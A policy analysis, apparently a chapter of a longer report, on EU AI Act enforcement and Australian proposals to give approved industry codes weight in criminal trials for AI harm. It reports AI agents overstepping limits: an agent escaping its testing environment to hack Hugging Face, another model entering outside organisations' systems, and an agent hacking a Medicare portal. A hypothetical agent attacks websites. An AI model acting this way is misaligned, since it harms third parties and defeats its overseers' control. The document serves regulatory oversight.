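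The campaigners' evidence shows that developers had better access and wanted a weaker code, but it is less clear how much they weakened it. The final text restored some of the protection for fundamental rights that the third draft had removed, so others had influence too.

### Enforcement since August 2026

During the code's first year, the AI Office could talk to companies but not compel them. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Office can demand documents and access to models, require a developer to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, have a model restricted or withdrawn. It can fine a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Models released before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

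The powers took effect just after two serious incidents. During the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations. Both companies had signed the safety chapter, which requires every developer to assess four risks, including loss of control and cyber offence. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was in talks with both companies by 31 July.

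The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. They went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, says in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies with systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026) described the requests as a preliminary step before any formal investigation.

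The Commission's language soon became tougher. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told AI providers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). In October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Virkkunen said the office's requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

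The investigation may depend on whether the Act covers the incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and Constantin reports that lawyers think this exempts the tests. The Commission could counter that Article 55 requires developers to deal with systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its release and use. The exemption also seems less likely to apply to a model that was already on the market when the developer tested it. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office could not rely on the code instead, even if a developer had promised in its framework to contain its models during testing, because the Office enforces the Act and the code only helps developers show that they comply with it.

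In November the Commission asked both companies for more details, including how many incidents there had been and what they had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter from researchers, campaigners and two members of the European Parliament. They wanted the Commission to go beyond information requests and, if necessary, impose fines and remove models from the market.

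The letter also pointed out that the most demanding duties rely on developers' self-reporting, and urged the EU to build the capacity to check it. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. It can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a tool through which whistleblowers can report violations (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The staff have to judge frameworks that differ between developers, and the companies that write them know far more about their own models than the staff do.

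## What weight should an approved code carry in a prosecution for failing to prevent AI harm?

The EU's AI Office can fine a developer or have a model withdrawn, but it cannot prosecute anyone. Australia is considering making it a crime for developers not to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm. If Parliament creates this offence, courts will have to decide which steps were reasonable. An approved code could determine the answer, influence it or have almost no effect on it.

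### The Medicare incident

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in Parliament, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then hacked into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the safeguards it normally puts on public models.

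OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, but it did not tell Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox meant for security tips from the public. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the access and for its response. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that the agent had obtained no personal details and that the direct effects were minor.

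OpenAI had not released this agent, so a code that covered only the steps before a model's release would have missed the incident.

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led a rapid review of the Australian Government's readiness for an AI-driven cyber incident. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* asked whether current offences and penalties were "sufficient and effective". Hacking offences usually require a person who meant to gain unauthorised access, and in an AI-driven incident there may be no such person. Taylor (2026), in *Humans or robots?*, quotes the defence lawyer Avinash Singh as saying that no current offence covers harm that AI causes "without human intent or negligence". PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* concluded that because the market rewards developers for moving quickly, regulation should create equally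 strong incentives for safety, with "meaningful consequences for harmful conduct".

### What recommendation 8 proposes

Recommendation 8 of the review asks the Attorney-General's Department to consider options for criminal law reform, in consultation with the federal police, the Department of Home Affairs and other agencies. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), officials may explore criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance", a separate failure-to-prevent offence, or both. That offence would cover a developer whose model engages in "harmful conduct" if the developer had not taken "reasonable steps" to prevent the harm, according to the wording quoted in Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

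On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations (Xinhua, *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers*, 2026). But this recommendation is only that officials consider an offence, so accepting it does not commit the government to creating one. Ten days later, EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026) reported that no change to the criminal law was in force and that the government planned more consultation before drafting legislation. The government expects to introduce a broader AI safety law in 2027, with six duties for frontier developers.

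The quoted wording of recommendation 8 does not mention codes or specify who would have to prove that the steps were reasonable. The Taiwanese news report *澳洲擬祭刑責防範 AI 危害 未設防線恐涉犯罪* (葉, 2026) states that a company would be liable unless it could prove its precautions were sufficient. The UK Bribery Act works that way, but Australia has not yet decided who would bear the burden of proof. 葉 more accurately notes that the British offence depends on an existing crime, bribery, whereas the Australian one would depend on what the model did. Parliament would therefore also have to define "harmful conduct", because a code cannot.

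Australia already has a failure-to-prevent offence for foreign bribery, and in August 2026 the government opened a consultation on another for modern slavery (Carolino, 2026, *Consultation opens for planned criminal offence for ‘failure to prevent’ modern slavery*).

### Five possible effects of a code

Parliament could give an approved code any of these effects in a criminal trial:

- Breaching the code is an offence in itself.
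- Following the code is a complete defence, which makes the code a safe harbour.
- Following the code creates a presumption that the company took reasonable steps, which the prosecution can rebut.
- Breaching the code shifts the burden of proof, so the company must show that it took reasonable steps in some other way.
- The code is only evidence, and the court gives it whatever weight it seems to deserve.

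Some of these can operate together, as the first two did in Braithwaite's scheme. A legislature could also combine a burden shift for companies that breach the code with a presumption for those that follow it.

A presumption helps a company more if the company would otherwise have the burden of proof. In a criminal trial, the prosecution normally has to prove every element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt. If one element is the failure to take reasonable steps, a presumption adds little because the court already presumes the company innocent. If the law instead makes the company prove that it took precautions, as the Bribery Act does, a presumption relieves it of that task.

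The evidence-only approach is common in workplace safety law. Australia's model workplace safety law lets a court use an approved code as evidence of what people knew about a hazard and of what was reasonably practicable. The Irish provision, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Use of codes of practice in criminal proceedings* (2005), covers both codes the safety authority published and codes it only approved. By contrast, the British government itself writes the guidance for companies on preventing bribery and fraud.

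### Approved codes in British workplaces

The closest working model for using an industry-drafted code in a criminal court is Great Britain's *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*. The Act gives employers broad duties, such as ensuring their workers' safety "so far as is reasonably practicable", and makes it a crime to breach them, while codes give the practical detail on how to meet them.

Under section 16, the Health and Safety Executive, the national workplace safety regulator, can approve a code written by itself or by someone else, but it must first consult and get a minister's consent. A trade association can therefore draft a code for the regulator to approve, as under Australia's Online Safety Act, but the Executive can also write its own without waiting for industry.

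Under section 17, failing to follow an approved code does not "of itself" make anyone liable. But if the prosecution alleges that a company broke a duty that a code covered at the time, the code is admissible. If the prosecution proves that the company did not follow a relevant part of the code, the court must treat the corresponding part of the case as proved, unless the court is satisfied that the company met the duty in another way.

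Suppose a code specifies guard rails around high platforms, but a builder uses safety nets instead. A worker falls and is hurt, and the prosecution proves that the code specified rails and that there were none. The builder can still win by showing that the nets protected workers well enough to satisfy the Act. Without good evidence of that, the builder will probably lose. The prosecution does not have to call experts to argue about nets in general, because the code already establishes what a builder would ordinarily do.

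Section 17 matters less than it first appears to, because section 40 of the Act already requires an employer that claims it was not reasonably practicable to do more to prove it. Section 17's rule would be considerably more important under a new AI offence that left the prosecution to prove a lack of reasonable steps than it is in Britain.

Section 17 gives a company no formal benefit for following the code. But the Executive's codes carry a standard notice that anyone who follows them will be doing enough to comply with the law on the "specific matters" they cover. A builder who follows a code on guard rails can therefore be reasonably confident that the rails comply with the law, but has no protection if the platform was rotten and the code did not deal with rot.

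### Codes in manslaughter trials

British law uses codes more loosely when an organisation is prosecuted over a death. The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 applies when the way an organisation manages its activities causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of its duty of care, meaning conduct far below what could reasonably be expected of it. Under section 8, the jury must consider whether the organisation broke health and safety law and, if so, how serious the failure was and how great a risk of death it created. The jury may also consider attitudes and accepted practices in the organisation that encouraged the failure, and any relevant health and safety guidance, including codes.

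The Act defines that guidance as codes and similar publications that an enforcing authority made or issued. A code that a trade association issued and the regulator only approved may therefore fall outside the definition. This probably makes little difference, because the same section lets the jury consider anything else it thinks relevant.

The first company convicted under the Act was Cotswold Geotechnical Holdings, in 2011, after one of its geologists died when the sides of a deep, unsupported pit collapsed on him. Prosecutors relied on well-known industry guidance that nobody should enter an unsupported pit more than 1.2 metres deep. The company routinely sent junior staff into deeper ones. The guidance did not bind the company and created no presumption, but it was powerful evidence because a jury could easily understand it and the company had plainly ignored it.

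In practice, a code's precision may matter more than its formal status. Codes for AI seldom contain a requirement as clear as 1.2 metres. The EU's code lets each developer choose its own limits on dangerous capabilities, and many duties in Australia's rules for AI services require only "appropriate" action. A prosecutor would struggle to prove a breach of such wording, whether breach was an offence, shifted the burden of proof or was only evidence.

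### A developer that followed an old code

Suppose a frontier AI developer is about to release a new agent and has followed every part of a two-year-old approved code. The code requires developers to test whether a model will comply when a user asks it to attack a computer system, but it does not mention agents that attack systems without being asked.

The developer also runs its own tests. In 1,000 long research tasks, the agent responds to an obstacle four times by trying to break into somebody else's website. The safety team recommends better monitoring, which would delay the release by six weeks. Executives decide to release the agent on schedule. Customers soon give it 50,000 such tasks a day, which would mean about 200 attempted break-ins daily at the rate in the tests. One attempt disables a hospital's appointment system for two days, and patients miss urgent treatment.

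The developer clearly built the model, and the model clearly caused harm. The trial is therefore about whether the developer took reasonable steps.

If the only crime is breaching the code, the developer cannot be convicted, because it did everything the code required and the code had no provision covering the danger. It also cannot be convicted if following the code is a complete defence. The test results would make no difference in court, even though the executives knew about the danger and could have reduced it.

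With a rebuttable presumption, the court starts by assuming that the developer took reasonable steps, and the test results are strong evidence against that assumption. But the prosecution has to obtain them, and a developer might not volunteer internal reports, so the presumption works best alongside duties to keep records and report incidents. If the presumption applies only to subjects the code covers, it does not arise in this case.

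If only a breach of the code shifts the burden of proof, the burden stays where the law originally placed it, because the developer complied. Compliance does not give the developer immunity, however. If the prosecution has the burden, it would have to show that a reasonable developer with these test results would have waited or added monitoring. The arguments would be much the same if the code were only evidence. The developer would point to its full compliance, and the prosecution would answer that the code was two years old and the test results were new. On these facts, a conviction seems likely under either rule.

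In a variation on this case, the code requires a particular filter on the agent's commands, but the developer replaces it with a newer monitoring system that catches more attacks in the developer's tests. One attack still gets through and causes the same harm.

| Effect of the code | Developer followed the code but ignored a danger it had found | Developer replaced the code's filter with a better system |
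|---|---|---|
| Breach is an offence | Not guilty of breaching the code | Guilty, however good the new system is |
| Compliance is a complete defence | Not guilty | Loses the defence, but can still argue that its steps were reasonable |
| Compliance creates a presumption | Probably guilty, if the prosecution gets the test results | No presumption, and the ordinary burden of proof applies |
| Breach shifts the burden | Probably guilty, without any shift | Not guilty if it proves that the new system was good enough |
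| Code is only evidence | Probably guilty | Probably not guilty |

If breaching the code is an offence, a developer that follows the code despite a known danger goes unpunished, while one that departs from it to use a better safeguard is punished. Making compliance a complete defence still protects the first developer and discourages the second from improving on the code. Delia Rickard advised against safe harbours in online safety law because of this same problem.

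The choice between shifting the burden of proof to the developer and treating the code only as evidence is closer. It matters most when a developer departs from the code and it is hard to tell whether its own method was adequate. The rapid review found that developers have "the greatest visibility" of their models' capabilities and behaviour. A developer that chose its own method should be able to explain why and produce its test results, whereas a prosecutor might need months of expert work to show that the method was inadequate. That is a good reason to shift the burden, but if the code is so vague that a developer cannot tell whether it has departed from it, treating the code only as evidence is fairer.

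### Companies helping to define their own crime

A company should not write the criminal law that applies to it. An approved code comes uncomfortably close to allowing this, particularly when only a few developers can afford to send specialists to drafting meetings to argue over every clause.

How much a code's omissions matter depends on its legal effect. If following the code is a complete defence, every omission narrows the crime. If the code only shifts the burden of proof, Parliament's test of reasonable steps still applies to everything the code omits, so the drafters can influence how a trial proceeds but cannot stop the court from considering a danger. Parliament had no power to disallow Australia's online safety codes. It could keep more control here by reserving the power to reject a code before the code has any effect in a criminal court, which would be a modest safeguard.

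Even then, the drafters would have some influence over the result. Judges and juries who know little about AI may treat an approved code as the normal standard of care, and a developer's lawyers will encourage them to. The best remedy is probably for the code to state that it is a minimum and does not cover every danger. The prosecution can also call independent experts to explain what the code missed.

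The code's effect in court also changes what companies will want to write. If compliance is a complete defence, they have reason to write detailed rules that are easy to meet, because detail makes the protection certain. If a breach shifts the burden of proof to the defendant, they have reason to write vague rules that nobody can be shown to have broken. The regulator therefore has to refuse drafts that are too vague as well as those that are too weak.

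### Codes that age

The hypothetical code was only two years old, but it already did not cover the danger that mattered. Approved codes in other fields can also become outdated. The Health and Safety Executive's *Management of health and safety at work* has an editorial note explaining that a 2003 amendment changed the law after the code was written. That change concerned civil claims, and a short note was enough to deal with it. A note would not be enough if a new ability in an AI model made a recommended safeguard useless, as could happen.

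AI may also be harder to write a code for because developers are still discovering what their models do, and drafters can hardly write a test for behaviour that nobody has seen. The rapid review warned that advanced systems would probably keep behaving in ways that are difficult to predict, monitor and control.

A code could expire after a year unless the regulator renewed it, so that companies could not rely indefinitely on old rules. But replacing a code can take years. Industry's last attempt to revise Australia's telecommunications code had run for 34 months when the regulator gave up on it. If revising an AI code took as long and the old code lapsed after the first year, courts would have no agreed text for almost two years. It would be better if defendants could no longer rely on an expired code but courts could still treat it as evidence of the minimum that developers once agreed to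 do.

Parliament could also deny protection for any danger the company knew about. This would deal with the hypothetical developer, but on its own it would discourage companies from running their own tests, because they would lose protection for any danger they found. The rule should therefore extend to dangers the company ought to have found. The code could help by requiring developers to look for risks it does not list, as the EU's safety chapter does.

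An old code can be unfair to defendants too. Section 17 applies to any code that was approved at the time of the alleged offence, even if its advice was out of date. A developer that had sensibly abandoned an obsolete test would therefore have to justify itself in court. The British approach would let it do so by proving that it met the duty in another way, which is tolerable if it kept good records. The regulator could prevent the problem by withdrawing the obsolete passage promptly.

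### Small firms and their rivals' rules

A small developer may have had no part in drafting the code and may work differently from the companies that did. If breaching the code shifts the burden of proof to the defendant, the developer can either adopt its rivals' methods or prepare to prove in a criminal court that its own methods are good enough. Large companies could, deliberately or not, write rules that only they can afford to follow.

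The strength of this objection depends largely on whom the law covers. It is serious if the law includes start-ups that adapt somebody else's model, but much weaker if only the few richest developers are covered. The Queenslander's *Good cop, bad cop* (2026) notes that the threshold for counting as a "frontier" company has not yet been settled. Company size also matters for penalties. A fine of A$109.2 million, the figure in the online safety law, would destroy most small companies, though The Queenslander points out that it might scarcely trouble the largest.

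However, a developer's small size is not a good reason to excuse a dangerous product. Cotswold Geotechnical had about eight employees when it was convicted, and the judge accepted that its £385,000 fine might put it out of business. People harmed by a model are no better off because its developer is small. A fair code would state the result each safeguard must achieve and give more than one way to achieve it. The regulator could also tell a small company in advance whether an alternative method was acceptable. That would take staff time, but much less than Braithwaite's proposal that the regulator approve a complete rulebook for every company.

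### Fair notice

People should be able to find out what the criminal law requires before they act, but a developer can learn little from the phrase "reasonable steps". Taylor reports that Singh questions whether criminal law is equipped to hold companies responsible for AI behaviour that may be unpredictable. In Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm*, Michael Duffy of Monash University welcomes the government's interest in the problem but expects that it will be difficult to prove fault and to work out whether a harm was foreseeable.

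An approved code reduces this problem because developers can learn from it some of what a court will expect. The code has to be public, free to read and clear about which parts are requirements and which are suggestions. Even without a code, the hypothetical developer could not complain of unfair surprise, because its own staff had described the danger to its executives. Prosecution would be harder if nobody had seen the danger. A court would then need evidence that other developers were already testing for it, or that the need to test was obvious.

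A burden shift also raises a question of fairness, because the defendant must prove its innocence on an important point. British courts have accepted this in workplace safety. In *R v Davies* (2002), the Court of Appeal upheld the employer's burden under section 40, partly because employers know what precautions they took and partly because the offence did not then carry a prison sentence. The first reason applies at least as strongly to AI developers, but the second might not, since an AI offence could carry a prison sentence. Bot Mutiny reports that Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, wants the people in charge of AI companies to be criminally liable because the companies are too rich for fines to matter. If Parliament agreed with him, it would be safer to shift the burden only for companies and leave the prosecution to prove its whole case against any individual who could go to prison.

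Parliament could also reserve the criminal offence for the worst conduct. Ed Santow of the University of Technology Sydney told Dynamic Business that civil penalties would be "much more useful". He compared AI to workplace safety, where unreasonable conduct brings a civil penalty and reckless disregard for safety can bring criminal charges. Under that approach, the regulator would deal with a developer that misread an unclear part of the code, while a developer that released an agent after watching it attack other people's websites could face criminal charges.

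## Would industry drafting with regulator approval suit frontier AI safety?

Australia's plan for frontier AI so far gives industry no formal drafting role. Several US proposals would leave the detailed rules to private organisations under government supervision. Supporters of approved industry codes have to show that the codes would work better than these alternatives, as well as better than no rules.

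### Australia's plan

Until 2026 Australia relied on voluntary guidance for AI. White & Case's *Australian AI Update* (2026) notes that in August 2025 the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended against mandatory guardrails. On 15 July 2026 the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced mandatory national standards instead. A new Office of AI in his department would draft them, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*, and the government expected to introduce legislation in early 2027.

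The July plan was mostly about data centres and copyright. After the Medicare breach, Albanese added an AI safety regulator and six duties for frontier developers, which he announced on 10 November. So (2026), in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*, lists the duties:

- maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment
- identify and reduce major risks from models
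- tell the government about cybersecurity incidents
- allow independent assessment of models
- publish and maintain safety and security frameworks
- respond to new standards as the technology changes

The duties would apply to every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia, according to Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach of a government portal* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reported that the government had not set penalty amounts or a date for the bill.

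The announcement did not say whether the Office of AI, the regulator, a minister or industry would decide which incidents companies must report, how quickly they must report them, and which tests count as an independent assessment. For now, companies' clearest role is to write their own safety frameworks, much as in Braithwaite's scheme, but the government has not said that the regulator would have to approve them. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, already requires large frontier developers to publish and follow their own frameworks, without requiring approval.

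An Australian parliamentary committee on AI wants closer supervision. In October it recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Its final report in November made more than 40 recommendations, including a permanent parliamentary committee to watch AI, alongside the new regulator, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*.

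OpenAI told the committee that it would support mandatory incident reporting, and has said it will work with the government on the legislation. Companies routinely offer this kind of help, but when a few developers hold most of the information, informal help could give them much of the influence they would have if they drafted the rules. Outsiders would not have the published drafts and refusals that show what the developers asked for.

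### Private regulators and self-regulatory bodies

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark proposed dividing the work differently. The government would set the results it wanted, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to design rules and inspections that achieve them. Each AI developer would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The government would check the results and could withdraw a regulator's licence.

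Hadfield and Clark argue that legislatures and agencies lack the specialised knowledge to turn public demands into rules for AI, while self-regulation leaves companies unaccountable to the public. A private regulator would win customers if it found a cheaper way to reach the required level of safety. A trade association has less reason to look for one, because its members do not normally choose between rival codes.

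A developer might also choose the regulator with the weakest requirements. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave top grades to many mortgage investments that later collapsed, and the banks selling those investments paid for the ratings. The FTC saw a similar conflict of interest in the children's privacy programmes. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, a private regulator might depend on one or two of them as customers.

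Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to identify lax regulators from their results. That could work for common harms such as car crashes, but not well for rare disasters. Suppose the customers of a good private regulator cause a disaster once in 200 years on average, and the customers of a bad one once in 50. Over a three-year licence, the good regulator has a 98.5 per cent chance of a clean record, and the bad one 94 per cent. The government would learn almost nothing from a clean record, so it would have to inspect the regulators' methods, which takes the expertise it was relying on them to provide.

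California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, proposed a similar system. Private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" would have certified AI models under the state's supervision, and certification would have helped developers defend themselves in lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The legislature did not pass the bill that year. Supporters have since promoted similar bodies under the name "independent verification organizations".

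The policy analyst Dean Ball made a related proposal in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Developers could opt in to certification by private bodies that the government authorises and oversees. Certified developers would be protected from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

Supporters of these schemes say that developers would get legal certainty and that the state would not have to write technical tests it doesn't understand. The obvious criticism is that developers would need the legal protection most when a certified model hurts someone, which is also when the certifier is most likely to have missed something. Injured people would then find it harder to sue, and developers would have less reason to look for dangers the certifier had not asked about.

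An industry self-regulatory body would be closer to the Australian codes. The usual model is FINRA, which has thousands of member firms. It writes rules for American stockbrokers and submits them to a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), for approval. The nearest equivalent in frontier AI is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. It works on safety research and shared practices but has no legal power to make rules. If it gained that power, any of its largest members could seriously damage it by leaving.

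| | Australia's plan | Regulatory markets | SB 813, as proposed in 2025 | A FINRA for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the detail? | Undecided, except that companies write their own frameworks | Licensed private regulators | Private certifying organisations | A body whose members are AI companies |
| What does government do? | Sets duties and enforces them | Sets results, licenses and checks | Designates and supervises the organisations | Approves or changes the rules |
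| Must developers take part? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if it follows FINRA |
| What is the main weakness? | The regulator may know too little | Developers may choose lenient regulators | Legal protection may cover dangers nobody checked | A few large members may control it |

### What a regulator needs to judge a draft

The rapid review of the Medicare breach found that developers see more of their models' behaviour than anyone else does, which is the best argument for letting them draft the codes. But PM&C also found that even the companies building the technology don't know the full extent of its risks. Unlike a telephone company, which knows how its own billing works, a frontier developer may not find out what an agent can do until the agent has done it.

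Suppose industry submits a draft code that requires developers to test an agent on 100 realistic tasks before release, and allows release only if the agent never tries to break into another system during the test. An agent that attempts a break-in once in every 1,000 tasks on average would have a 90 per cent chance of passing, assuming the tasks are independent. If the code required 3,000 tasks, the chance would fall to 5 per cent.

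Anyone can do this calculation, but only someone who has seen the developers' records knows whether real agents attempt a break-in once in 100 tasks or once in 100,000. The regulator needs that information to tell whether 100 tests is a serious requirement. It also needs its own tests that developers have not seen, because a developer that knows the questions can train a model to pass. Finally, it needs access to models without their usual filters, which can hide what a model can do.

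The Australian proposals would provide some of this. The defence minister, Richard Marles, argued for independent assessment of models (The Straits Times, *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards*, 2026). The parliamentary committee wants companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training those models in Australia. According to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, the regulator would also work with the government's AI Safety Institute on technical oversight.

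According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *AI safety science*, Australia has joined other countries in testing AI agents for risks such as data leaks, fraud and cyber threats, and cooperates with frontier developers under memorandums of understanding. Such agreements are normally voluntary, so a regulator that has to judge a code needs a legal right to the information developers share under them.

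Staff and money are the weakest part. The government committed just under A$30 million to the institute, according to MinterEllison's *Australia introduces a national AI plan*. *Red warning light*, from the Australian research centre ADM+S, puts the British institute's funding in a 2025 spending review at about A$460 million and OpenAI's 2025 research and development spending at US$19 billion. At that rate, OpenAI spends the equivalent of the Australian institute's funding in less than half a day. The comparison exaggerates the problem a little, because checking a safeguard costs far less than building a model, and Australia can share tests with its allies.

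The rapid review suggested secondments and staff exchanges with frontier developers. These would bring in knowledge quickly but would carry some risk of the cultural capture that Carpenter and Moss describe.

Industry drafting would therefore save the government little of this expense, because a regulator needs access, tests and staff to tell a good draft from a bad one. A regulator that has all three could write much of the code itself. Developers would still know more about what a safeguard costs and whether engineers can build it, but they could explain that in comments on a regulator's draft, as companies did when eSafety wrote its standards.

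### How far models advance while people draft

The evaluation organisation METR measures AI progress by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

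The second round of Australian codes took about 14 months from formal notice to the last registrations, and about 20 months for all the codes to come into force. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow about 15-fold in 14 months and 47-fold in 20 months.

| Process | Months | Growth in time horizon at METR's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum drafting period under the Online Safety Act (120 days) | 4 | 2-fold |
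| EU code, from first meeting to the Commission's confirmation | 10 | 7-fold |
| eSafety's own standards, from refusing the drafts to registration | 13 | 12-fold |
| Australia's second round, to registration | 14 | 15-fold |
| Australia's second round, to full effect | 20 | 47-fold |
| Failed revision of the telecommunications code | 34 | 700-fold |

Suppose the best model could do ten-hour tasks when the regulator asked for a code. By the time the code was registered, the best model would be able to do tasks of about 150 hours, or nearly four working weeks. By the time the code was fully in force, the figure would be 470 hours, or almost three months of full-time work.

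These figures measure task length, mostly in software, so a model that can complete tasks 15 times as long isn't necessarily 15 times as dangerous. The extra length might not affect one risk but greatly affect another, for example if a model that could manage only the first stage of a cyberattack can now complete it. The doubling time could also change, so the last row in particular is an illustration, not a forecast.

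A regulator's own rules take time too, as the row for eSafety's standards shows. At least five and a half months will pass between the July announcement of Australia's frontier plan and the earliest date the government gave for introducing a bill, which Parliament would then have to debate. At METR's rate, time horizons nearly triple in those five and a half months.

Slow approval is a bigger problem for some rules than for others. A duty to report a break-in within three days will still make sense when models are far more capable. But a list of 40 hacking exercises that every model must fail before release could be useless within a year, because the next generation may pass them all. Approval schemes are too slow for such a list unless the regulator can update it without repeating the whole approval process.

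Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, has said that frontier AI requires governments to respond to "risks we cannot yet fully evidence". Industry drafting is poorly suited to such risks because companies can reasonably object that nobody has shown a proposed safeguard to be necessary, and can keep objecting until something goes wrong. Officials can also wait too long for evidence, but they have less reason to do so because they do not pay for the safeguard.

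### Why developers' interests differ from the public's

Suppose a safeguard would cost a developer A$20 million and reduce the chance of a A$10 billion disaster by one percentage point. The safeguard is worth A$100 million to society on average, so the developer should adopt it. But if the disaster would cost the developer at most A$500 million in penalties, lawsuits and lost business, the safeguard is worth at most A$5 million to the developer. A developer acting purely in its financial interest would argue against putting the safeguard in a code.

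The gap is widest for the worst harms, because a company cannot lose more than it has. Many of the victims may also have no dealings with the company. Frontier developers share a reputation, though not a grid as electricity companies do, so a disaster at one could bring harsh rules for all. A developer racing its rivals may still prefer to take the risk.

Because there are few frontier developers, the regulator can follow each one closely, but each is also harder to replace. If a trade association for thousands of small firms threatens to stop cooperating, the regulator can usually carry on. A frontier developer could delay its products in Australia, and the government might have no local alternative. In the bargaining model, this means the regulator loses more by refusing a draft, so industry can submit a weaker one.

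Moving the drafting to government would not remove the temptation to go easy on developers. The rapid review advised the government to keep encouraging developers to set up research, training and safety work in Australia, and expected this to increase the government's leverage. But the investment may also give the companies leverage, because the government would not want them to leave. According to PM&C's *Office of AI*, the office's jobs include both coordinating the design of the new standards and unlocking AI training in Australia. An official with both jobs may hesitate over a rule that could lead a company to build its data centre elsewhere. This is a good reason to let the new regulator, rather than the Office of AI, write or approve the safety details.

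### Rivals in the same room

Joint drafting is risky under competition law because companies that meet to write a safety code may end up discussing how much each will spend on safety or when each will release its next model. They may also agree, openly or not, that none of them will do more than the code requires.

Carmakers have colluded to hold back pollution controls. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused American manufacturers of conspiring to delay these controls while supposedly cooperating to develop them, and the companies settled the case. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum, although they had the technology to do so. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the cartel. A frontier AI code could similarly hold back safety work if developers treated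 it as a limit on what they would spend on safety.

Competition law can also discourage agreements that would protect people. Suppose the developers want a clause barring them all from releasing a model above a certain level of hacking ability until a particular safeguard exists. Their lawyers might tell them to leave it out, because an agreement between rivals to hold back products would ordinarily raise suspicions of a cartel.

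Governments can let companies draft a code together without breaching competition law. Australia's competition regulator, the ACCC, can authorise an agreement whose public benefits outweigh its harm to competition, but it normally has six months to decide. At METR's rate, AI models' time horizons (the length of tasks they can complete) would triple in that time. Parliament could instead exempt the drafting from competition law in the act that sets it up. The exemption should be narrow, with an official from the regulator at every meeting, published minutes and a ban on discussing prices, spending or planned release dates.

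Braithwaite's original scheme avoids much of the problem because each company writes its own rulebook. It suits frontier AI better than it suited most of the industries he discussed, since there are so few companies. Many already have safety frameworks they could start from. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025), part of an international scientific report on AI safety, found that 12 companies had published frontier safety frameworks in 2025, although it described their implementation as mixed.

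A regulator could compare the frameworks and ask the company with the weakest testing to match the strongest. As Braithwaite intended, one reluctant company could not hold up the rest. If each review took four specialists three months, 12 reviews a year would occupy 12 full-time staff, which a new regulator could manage. It would probably need more staff if companies revised their frameworks with every major model. But the public would have a dozen frameworks to read instead of one code, and companies would ask to keep parts of them secret.

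### Who would represent the public?

Hardly anyone outside the companies could follow a negotiation on a question such as how to test whether an agent hides its intentions. The Gradient Institute, Harmony Intelligence and Good Ancestors Policy were among the contributors from Australian industry and civil society to the international scientific report. Such groups could check a technical draft, but there are few of them, and they do not necessarily represent the people a failure would hurt.

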